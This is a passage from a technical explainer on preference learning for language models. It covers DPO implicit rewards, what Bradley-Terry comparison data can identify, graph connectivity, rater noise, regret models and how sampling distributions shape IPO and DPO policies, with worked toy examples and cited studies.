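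The theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability and that β is positive. Every class then contains the implicit reward of some policy π. By the formula for the optimal policy, calculating Z(x) for any reward in the class and subtracting β log Z(x) from that reward gives the implicit reward of its optimal policy π*.

Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1, which means f(x) is 0 and the two policies are the same.

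In the toy case, (1, 2, 0), (11, 12, 10) and (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33) all belong to one class. At β = 1, only the last is an implicit reward, because it is the only one for which Z equals 1. Changing β or the reference model changes which member is the implicit reward. In the earlier table, the implicit rewards change with β, but the gaps between them stay at 1 and 2.

The zero point of an implicit reward therefore doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. A positive value means the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does, and a negative value means it gives less. Response A, for example, has a true reward of 1 but a negative implicit reward at all three values of β. For the same reason, comparing implicit rewards across prompts doesn't show which prompt received the better response.

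Subtracting β log Z(x) leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may make that policy easier to reach by reinforcement learning. If every response to a prompt has a high reward, an algorithm like PPO tends to reinforce whatever the policy produces, good or bad, and needs many samples to distinguish better responses from worse ones. The usual remedy is to subtract an estimate of the expected reward for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that missing or poor estimates make PPO training unstable, and point out that implicit rewards need no such correction.

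### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The derivation also works in reverse. Take any policy π that gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference model does, and use its implicit reward as the reward in the RLHF objective. The partition function becomes

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) = 1

and the formula for the best policy returns π itself. Every such policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, however it was made. In the toy case, a policy with probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) answers C, the worst response, most of the time. Its implicit rewards at β = 1 are −0.92, −1.10 and 1.25, and it is the best possible policy for them.

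This makes the implicit reward a convenient way to describe any kind of fine-tuning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) treats the log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from as a reward that captures what fine-tuning added. The method can apply the log-ratio from a pair of small models to a larger pretrained model. This could work only if the small models' log-ratio suits the larger model, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

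*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the converse to argue that both SFT and DPO implicitly learn a reward function embedded in the training data. This is reasonable for DPO, whose loss fits implicit rewards to recorded choices, but SFT has no comparable step. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, SFT produces a policy that matches the distribution of the example responses. The log-ratio then measures how much more common a response is among the examples than in the reference model's output. If the example writers often open with the same polite phrase, responses with that phrase will get a high implicit reward whether or not anyone prefers them.

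The calculation also works for two unrelated models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference in log-probabilities between two separately pretrained families, Llama and Gemma, as an implicit reward, and searches the vocabulary for the tokens that score highest and lowest. The raw differences were a poor guide because many tokens are very unlikely under both models. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.8. The study therefore weights each difference by the token's probability under a mixture of the two models. The weighted scores are easier to interpret, but they are no longer the reward for which either model is optimal.

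Even so, these comparisons showed that the two families' log-probabilities differ on words about agency and communion (roughly, achievement and connection with others) in the same way as the scores of reward models built on those families. That finding came from checking the log-ratios against separate reward models and couldn't have been predicted from the converse alone.

Some other facts about implicit rewards are true by definition, though they can look like empirical findings. For instance, a policy's implicit reward is always higher on average for its own responses than for the reference model's, unless the two models are identical. The average is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the policy's responses and −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) for the reference model's. For the optimal toy policy at β = 1, these averages are 0.21 and −0.23. A rise in the implicit reward of a model's responses during training is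 therefore not evidence that the responses got better, since the same rise would occur if every label had been reversed.

The converse alone does not justify calling the implicit reward an estimate of what raters value. The derivation supports that description if the raters follow Bradley-Terry, the comparisons are extensive enough, and training finds the policy that minimises the loss. Whether a particular model comes close to meeting these conditions is an empirical question.

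### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments mostly tested whether DPO produces good policies. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs, and labelled the more positive continuation in each pair as the chosen one, so the labels had none of the noise that Bradley-Terry assumes. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It outperformed even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since that version had the true reward, it must have stopped short of the optimum.

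The other experiments had no known true reward. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The same policies also summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. There, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

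For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the untuned base model. They instead found that DPO performed similarly to sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. All these comparisons measured the quality of the policies' own responses, not how well the policies' implicit rewards would rank responses from other sources.

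## Which rewards can preference data tell apart?

Suppose that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that developers can collect unlimited judgements. The developers then know the preference probability of every pair they ask about. Two reward functions that give the same probabilities for all those pairs fit the data equally well, and more judgements of the same pairs can't separate them. Such functions form an equivalence class, which developers can identify from the data, but they can't tell which of its members is the true reward.

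At best, comparisons within prompts can narrow the reward down to one of the classes in the DPO paper's theorem, whose members differ only by a prompt-level shift. Real datasets usually narrow it down less, because raters compare only some of the pairs of responses.

### Links between responses

A comparison graph has a node for each response and a link between any two responses that raters compared. For a linked pair, the log-odds of the choice give the difference between the two rewards. In the toy case, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so B's reward is 1 higher than A's and 2 higher than C's. A's reward must then be 1 higher than C's, even if nobody compared A with C. Whenever a path of links joins two responses, adding the differences along the path gives the difference between their rewards.

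Preference data can determine the gap between two responses' rewards only if a chain of comparisons connects the responses. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) credits this requirement to Kendall's 1955 work: if no comparison links two groups, there is no basis for ranking members of one against members of the other. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the preference probability within either pair.

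For n responses in k unlinked groups, the data determine n − k independent reward differences and leave each group's offset free. Moving all the offsets by the same amount is a prompt-level shift, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, but moving one group relative to another does. If raters had compared only A and B in the toy case, the data would determine the optimal policy's odds of B over A, but its probability of C could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

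Fang and colleagues note that researchers often assume identifiability without defining it, and they define it relative to the comparison graph. On a connected graph, a constraint such as requiring the scores to sum to zero makes them unique. DPO's implicit reward satisfies a different constraint, Z(x) = 1, which also removes the prompt-level shift.

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, never responses to different prompts. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and one pair for each therefore determines 100,000 differences in reward, but a separate constant could be added to both rewards for each prompt without changing these differences. If a reward model gives a score of 3 to a poem written for one prompt and a score of 1 to a proof written for another, the data don't support the difference of 2. The overall level of the scores for each prompt depends on the network's architecture, its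 starting weights and how it generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a reward model's scores away from the labelled responses are likewise "learned rather than observed".

A reward function with shared parameters can determine some reward differences between responses that were never compared. Suppose a response's reward is a·(1 if correct) + b·(1 if it cites a source). Pairs on one prompt that differ only in correctness determine a, and pairs on another prompt that differ only in citation determine b. If a = 2 and b = 0.5, then on a third prompt a correct answer without a source must score 1.5 higher than a wrong answer with one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states more generally that comparisons identify only those directions in parameter space that change reward differences. A weight on the prompt's topic, for example, would cancel from every pair because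 both responses share the prompt. The inferred differences are only as reliable as the assumption that a and b are the same for every prompt.

### Reward scale and rater noise

Even on a connected graph, the size of the rewards depends on an assumption about how careful the raters are. Give raters a sensitivity λ, so that they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(λ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

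Raters with λ near 0 choose almost at random, and raters with a large λ rarely pick the worse response. Only the product λr appears in the formula, so raters with λ = 2 and rewards (1, 2, 0) behave exactly like raters with λ = 1 and rewards (2, 4, 0). The usual Bradley-Terry model sets λ to 1, which means measuring reward in log-odds, so fitting it yields λr.

The optimal policy for the fitted reward is proportional to π_ref · exp(λr/β), which is the optimal policy for the true reward with β/λ in place of β. The table shows the effect in the toy case at β = 1.

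| Raters' sensitivity λ | How often they prefer B to A | Fitted rewards of A, B, C (C set to 0) | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 |
| 1 | 73% | 1, 2, 0 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| 2 | 88% | 2, 4, 0 | 0.18, 0.81, 0.01 |

Training on preferences from less careful raters produces a policy that stays closer to the reference model. With λ = 0.5, the policy gives A a slightly higher probability than B, although B has the higher reward.

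A λ that is the same for every prompt probably does little harm, because developers who tune β by looking at the resulting policies will compensate for it without knowing its value. They can't do this if λ varies between prompts. If raters are twice as consistent about arithmetic as about poems, a single β acts as a penalty half as strong on arithmetic prompts as on poetry prompts.

For this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) mostly leave the noise level out of their formulas in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They mention an exception when the training loss includes a term besides the preference loss, since rescaling the reward may change that term. For instance, the scale would matter if the loss penalized large rewards.

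### Why mistakes are informative

If raters never made mistakes, they would always prefer B to A and A to C, whether B's reward were 2 or 100. Error-free choices therefore determine the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps. With Bradley-Terry noise, raters choose the lower-reward response less often as the gap grows, so the frequency of these reversals measures the gap.

Rater mistakes also make chains of comparisons more useful. If raters always prefer B to A and B to C, their choices don't show how A and C rank against each other. When raters sometimes make mistakes, the Bradley-Terry model can use how often they choose B in each comparison to estimate how far A and C each fall below B, which gives their order.

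Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2023) prove that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones, but caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If raters instead clicked the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, every preference probability would be 0.9 or 0.1, and the data would show only the order of the rewards, as noiseless comparisons do. Even reasonable noise models imply different relative gaps. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap behind a 99% preference is 4.6 times the gap behind a 73% preference, while under Thurstone's normal noise it is 3.8 times.

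Measuring a gap this way takes repeated judgements of the same pair, or of pairs that the network treats as similar. Preference data usually consists of binary labels, which give the direction of a preference but not its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength from other signals, such as how quickly a rater answered, since faster answers often go with stronger preferences. Some raters are slower than others, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one rater's answers. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to higher-ranked comparisons. A group with a single comparison contributes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

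In experiments with simulated raters and response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times may be less informative, because raters can also answer quickly when they aren't paying attention.

### When the best-fitting scores are infinite

With limited data, the maximum-likelihood scores may not be finite. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and C loses all 10 comparisons with A and all 10 with B. The best-fitting gap between A and B is finite, but the likelihood keeps rising as C's score falls, so C's best-fitting score is minus infinity.

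L. R. Ford gave the necessary and sufficient condition for unique, finite scores in 1957, and Fang and colleagues restate it. However we divide the responses into two non-empty groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. This is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, in which one group might win every comparison with the other.

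If every response had its own free score, a prompt with one preference pair and one judgement would have no finite best fit, because the chosen response has never lost. Most preference datasets would therefore have no finite best fit. Shared parameters, early stopping or a penalty on large scores can keep the gaps between scores finite.

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* proposes a penalty that adds a small number of fictitious wins, ε, to both sides of every pair that was compared. This gives finite scores whenever the comparison graph is connected. For a pair with a single judgement, the rater's choice determines which item scores higher, but the size of the fitted gap depends only on ε. The gap is log((1 + ε)/ε), which is 2.4 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01.

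### Enough for what?

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what developers do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe both the data source and the use as functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the data that raters with reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be the result that developers want, such as an optimal policy. If R* is the true reward, a learning algorithm could end up with any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The data suffice for the use if

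f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

When preference data can't tell some rewards apart, the ambiguity is harmless as long as all of those rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

The table shows the results of this test for four uses of a language-model reward, assuming unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses within each prompt and raters whose λ is known.

| Use of the reward | Bradley-Terry choices | Error-free choices |
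| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | Enough | Enough |
| Finding the optimal policy at a given β | Enough | Not enough |
| Comparing two models' average rewards on the same prompts | Enough | Not enough |
| Deciding which of two prompts received the better response | Not enough | Not enough |

In the third row, the prompt-level shifts cancel only because both models answer the same prompts. The last row rules out some uses of reward models, such as finding a chatbot's worst answers by sorting all its conversations by score. That may work to some extent, but only if the network happens to give different prompts comparable levels.

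Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. Absolute ratings would complement comparisons in this way by identifying prompt-level shifts. One trustworthy rating per prompt would determine that prompt's offset, and comparisons could determine the reward differences between its responses.

### Comparing sequences of actions

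Skalse and colleagues mainly study agents that take many actions in a row, such as robots. A trajectory is the agent's sequence of states and actions. Each transition from one state to the next has a reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ. Raters compare two trajectories, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the returns as scores. Text generation fits this description if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each action adds a token.

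If raters compare complete trajectories, two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable even with unlimited data. One affects only transitions the agent can never reach. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the return of a complete trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change.

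Because of potential shaping, comparisons of a language model's whole responses can't show which tokens earned the reward. A suitable Φ can move all of a response's reward to its last token, or spread it over earlier ones, without changing any comparison. Skalse and colleagues let raters compare trajectories with different starting states, which leaves only a single overall constant undetermined. But people rating a language model's responses compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, which is the prompt-level shift again.

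Letting raters compare fragments of any length removes nearly all the ambiguity about the reward. Raters can then compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the comparisons reveal each transition's reward in absolute terms. Only the rewards of impossible transitions stay undetermined. For a language model, raters would have to judge whether a sentence is better than no text at all.

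Noiseless comparisons of fragments never determine the reward's scale, and in some environments they leave much more undetermined. Comparisons of gambles would also reveal the relative sizes of differences in return. Suppose raters choose reliably between a certain A and a gamble that gives B with some probability and C otherwise. The probability at which they switch to the gamble, one half in the toy case, shows where A lies between C and B. Choices between all such gambles over trajectories determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and a constant shift. This is a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Skalse and colleagues translate into statements about rewards. Language-model raters aren't usually asked to compare gambles, though perhaps they should be.

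Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations when the environment changes. Demonstrations can reveal how good an action is on average over its possible outcomes, but not how good each outcome is. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be essentially arbitrary wherever a new environment gives those outcomes different probabilities. Comparisons of fragments do reveal the reward of each outcome that can occur in training.

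All these results assume that the learning algorithm uses a correct model of how raters behave. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the assumed model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. It covers rewards inferred from what people do rather than from comparisons.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

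Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare segments of behaviour by adding up the rewards in them. For example, an agent in a maze might receive a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the exit. In one two-step segment it walks towards the exit, and in another it walks away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so a rater who judged by the sum would be indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the first.

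Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, or how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, a segment's regret is

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onwards. In the maze, V* is minus the distance to the exit. The agent that walks towards the exit has zero regret. The one that walks away spends 2 and ends up 2 steps further off, for a regret of 4. The probability of preferring segment 1 is then σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

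They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited data always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise, and give three situations where the summed-reward model isn't:

- Raters make no mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either −10 or a prize with equal probability. With a prize of 11 the risky action is better, and with a prize of 9 the safe one is, but raters rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases.
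- Tasks can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour. If each step in the maze earned 1 instead of costing 1, the agent should never leave.
- Each segment is one step long. The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor, which can also affect the best policy.

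The second case is compatible with the result that Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments determine nearly everything about the reward, because Skalse and colleagues include comparisons between fragments of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues consider only fragments of equal length.

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van gains $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. The volunteers then compared pairs of short segments, giving 1,812 usable preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there was little data, but both models always reached near-optimal performance with large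 amounts.

This is decent evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment, at least in a game whose rules they have just learned. It is weaker evidence for regret, which assumes that raters can recognise the best move, because few raters could do that for a long technical conversation.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case where raters judge by regret but developers fit the summed-reward model. The fitted function then estimates the optimal advantage, which is how much an action changes expected total reward compared with acting optimally. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. If the estimate were exact, using it as a reward would give the same optimal policies as the true reward. Reinforcement learning would also be unnecessary, since an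 agent could pick the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

Estimation errors can do more damage. If the highest fitted value in some states is above zero, an agent may endlessly repeat a loop whose values add up to a positive total instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the highest total available from such loops, and that the mistaken approach can still perform reasonably well if developers address this problem.

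The two models agree when comparing single responses to a single prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt and end the episode, so V*(start) cancels and V*(end) is zero. The models can disagree in a conversation, where a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a better answer later. If raters take the later turns into account, their comparisons of replies reflect the optimal advantage, and training the policy to maximise the score of each reply on its own makes sense. Under the summed-reward interpretation, the same training would ignore all future reward, as Knox and colleagues point out about the training of ChatGPT and similar systems.

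Comparisons of replies to the same message can't determine how much of a score reflects future reward. The optimal advantage equals the expected total reward after a reply minus V* for the conversation so far. Subtracting V* is a prompt-level shift, so the expected total reward and the optimal advantage are in the same equivalence class.

### How much data it takes

A connected graph guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data. Long chains of comparisons are inefficient because errors accumulate. In a chain of ten responses, the estimated gap between the first and last is the sum of nine estimated gaps, and if those nine are independent, their variances add too. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) uses effective resistance to handle arbitrary graphs. If each comparison is treated as a unit resistor, resistances in series add up and parallel routes reduce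 the total. Estimates of the gap between two responses should be good when many short routes connect them.

When pairs are chosen at random, relatively few comparisons are enough to recover the scores. Fang and colleagues report that the estimated scores of n objects all converge to the true scores if each pair is compared with probability at least of order (log n)/n. For 1,000 objects, this means comparing each one with about seven others, up to a constant factor.

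These results give every object its own score, while a reward model uses one function for all responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to this case. Take any two reward functions f and g that the network could represent. Their connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

E[(gap under f − gap under g)²] / Var[f − g]

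where the expectation runs over the compared pairs, and the variance is taken within prompts over the responses on which developers will use the reward. If two functions agree on every compared pair but disagree on those responses, the connectivity is zero and the data can't choose between them. A small positive value means that large disagreements leave only faint traces in the comparisons.

When each response has its own score, this measure reduces to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a graph in two. For ten responses, spreading comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs gives a Fiedler value about 20 times as high as spreading the same number over nine pairs that link the responses in a chain.

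Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated gaps is at most a constant times C/λ_conn. Here λ_conn is the connectivity, and C grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with more data. What matters for ranking is whether an error is large enough to reverse a pair. An error smaller than the true gap, or margin, can't do so. For any threshold k, this leads to

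accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D · C/(k² · λ_conn)

where D is a constant and the margin is taken as a positive number. For example, if 90% of pairs have a true margin of at least 1 and the mean squared error of the gaps is 0.2, errors of 1 or more can affect at most 20% of pairs. At least 70% must be in the right order.

Their experiments with 16 artificial items support both parts of the bound. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made them easier to learn from small samples. Choosing rejected responses that were nearly always terrible, or nearly always excellent, lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, as expected of a worst-case measure.

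Large margins and high connectivity can also conflict. In these experiments, multiplying all the true scores by a constant widened the margins but reduced connectivity. Connectivity probably fell because a few excellent responses then made up nearly all the chosen ones, so the data contained few comparisons among the rest.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on data from one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model.

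| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity could explain why it did better than the two safety-focused datasets, despite its smaller margins. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. The margins in the table are also those the models learned, whereas the theorem concerns the true margins, which nobody can observe. Connectivity looks like a useful warning sign, but four datasets aren't enough evidence to predict accuracy from it.

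## What is learned when preferences break the Bradley-Terry model?

Minimising the pairwise loss produces scores whether or not raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can represent their preferences, but the loss still has a minimum and DPO still trains a policy towards it. The meaning of the scores then depends heavily on which pairs the developers compared.

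### Which datasets fit the model

Pukdee and colleagues begin with the dataset and make no assumption about how raters choose. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the probability that a preference pair has y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. They prove that Bradley-Terry can reproduce the dataset's preference probabilities exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

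P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair that the dataset compares. This is the odds-product rule again, with h as the strength, but it applies only to compared pairs. Raters with cyclic preferences can therefore produce a dataset that fits perfectly, as long as nobody compares the pair that would complete the cycle.

A dataset always meets the condition if its chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources. Suppose that, for each prompt, chosen responses come from a distribution p₊ and rejected ones from p₋. Then P(y, y′) = p₊(y) · p₋(y′), and dividing by P(y′, y) gives the condition with h = p₊/p₋. The score is

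r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

The Olmo 3 reasoning data come close to this case, since a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. If no later filtering linked the two, the data fit Bradley-Terry even though no rater compared the responses. The score measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response, which may or may not track quality. With β = 1 and the small model as the reference, the optimal policy under standard DPO would be the large model, because multiplying the small model's probability p₋ by p₊/p₋ gives the large model's probability p₊.

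Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is sufficient for preference data to fit the Bradley-Terry model, but not necessary. When raters who follow Bradley-Terry compare two samples from one language model, the data fit even though the chosen and rejected responses usually aren't independent. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that some dataset with independent chosen and rejected responses would have the same preference probabilities. They suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, but concede that dependence is hard to test for in data as complex as text.

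### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose raters prefer i to j with probability p, and the fitted model predicts q. The average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the raters' choice, which training can't change, and KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues add this up over the dataset and prove that minimising the loss means minimising the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. If Bradley-Terry fits, the minimum is zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the weights decide which pairs the model gets wrong.

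If each response has its own score, setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that each response's predicted number of wins at the minimum equals its actual number of wins in the data.

Suppose preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. If developers compare the three pairs equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so the three scores are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits both pairs exactly. Its odds of A over C are (7/3)², or about 5.4, so it predicts that A beats C with probability 0.84, although the true probability is 0.3. The table adds two intermediate cases.

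| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C | Order of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.84 | A, B, C |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.55 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | all equal |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.46 | 0.42 | C, B, A |
| *Raters' actual preferences* | *0.70* | *0.30* | *none* |

The ranking reverses even though the raters are the same in every row. With the first row's data, a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy answers A more than 99.9% of the time, although raters would choose C over A in 70% of comparisons.

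More data doesn't remove the error that arises when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In an experiment with artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that they no longer fitted the model, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry fit the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were near the expected ones in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. Separately, a limited network can fit imperfectly even when the preferences follow the model.

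### Bad fits without a cycle

Preferences can follow a consistent ranking and still break the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier misspelling example, A′ is a copy of A with one misspelled word, and B is a different response of similar quality. Suppose raters prefer A to A′ 98% of the time, but prefer A to B and B to A′ only 51% of the time.

| Comparison | Raters | Fit with equal sampling | Fit if 80% of comparisons are A against A′ |
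| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over A′ | 98% | 81% | 94% |
| A over B | 51% | 68% | 80% |
| B over A′ | 51% | 68% | 80% |

Both fits get the order right but the gaps badly wrong. Near-copies make the model overestimate how much better A is than B, and collecting more of them increases the error. At β = 1, the policy trained on the last column's data would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by about 4, although raters hardly distinguish the two.

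Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split any set of log-odds into differences between scores and a circular part. If the log-odds of every pair are known, a response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, including zero for itself. In the 0.7 cycle, all the scores are zero and the log-odds of 0.85 are entirely circular. In the misspelling example, A scores 1.31, B scores 0 and A′ scores −1.31, which leaves a circular part of 1.27 in favour of A over A′, A′ over B and B over A. So preferences can have a large circular part even when a majority ranking exists.

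Okahara and colleagues explain that comparing every pair equally often recovers the score part from numerical margins, such as goal differences, but not from wins and losses, because the sigmoid distorts the average. With equal sampling, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.74 instead of 1.31.

### How the choice of opponents shapes the policy

In practice, developers rarely choose pairs one by one. They sample responses from some distribution μ, often a language model, and compare them. If both responses in a pair are independent samples from μ, the rule about matching wins becomes

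Σ_j μ_j P(i ≻ j) = Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j)

The left side is response i's win rate against a random response from μ. The right side increases with r_i, so the fitted scores always rank responses by this win rate. A DPO policy's implicit rewards do the same if training reaches the minimum. A response's reward therefore depends partly on the responses it is compared against.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this dependence mainly in identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the win rate itself as the reward. Its objective is the policy's win rate against μ minus the usual KL penalty, and its optimal policy is

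π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(win rate of y against μ / β)

(In their notation, β is the inverse of the penalty's weight.) Since a win rate lies between 0 and 1, IPO can multiply the reference model's odds between two responses by at most e^{1/β}. DPO has no such limit. If one response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows.

Ranking by win rate can put the majority's favourite second. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response in a majority of comparisons. But if opponents are sampled equally from all three responses, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 66%, counting a comparison with an identical response as half a win. If nearly all the opponents are copies of A, A comes first.

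Chen and colleagues prove that for any set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ makes IPO rank that winner first, but no single μ does so for every such set. They also construct preferences with a consistent majority ranking for which the choice of μ can put the best response anywhere except last. These results concern order, so they also apply to DPO's implicit rewards under the same sampling. Strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley-Terry implies, rules out such reversals.

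It isn't obvious that A should come first, because it beats B only narrowly, while B beats C far more reliably than A does. If users would otherwise often get C, B seems the better response to train towards. Ranking the Condorcet winner first is a reasonable requirement for an election, but developers may also care about the size of a win.

Even when sampling doesn't change how responses are ranked, it affects how concentrated an IPO policy becomes. Two good responses both beat gibberish almost every time, so their win rates barely differ when most opponents are gibberish. The difference is much larger against good opponents. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling more from the better responses widens the gaps between the leading ones. The same change would not affect DPO's optimum if raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

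### Repeated rounds of training

The effects can compound when the trained policy generates the next round's responses, as in online DPO. Chen and colleagues model this with two parameters. The parameter λ is the share of the sampling distribution that comes from the current policy, and the exponent α sets how closely the reference model follows that policy, from α = 0 (a fixed reference) to α = 1 (always the latest policy).

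With a three-way cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 0.5 + a, and a uniform starting reference, the policy that answers A, B and C equally often reproduces itself in every round. But it is unstable under IPO if

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

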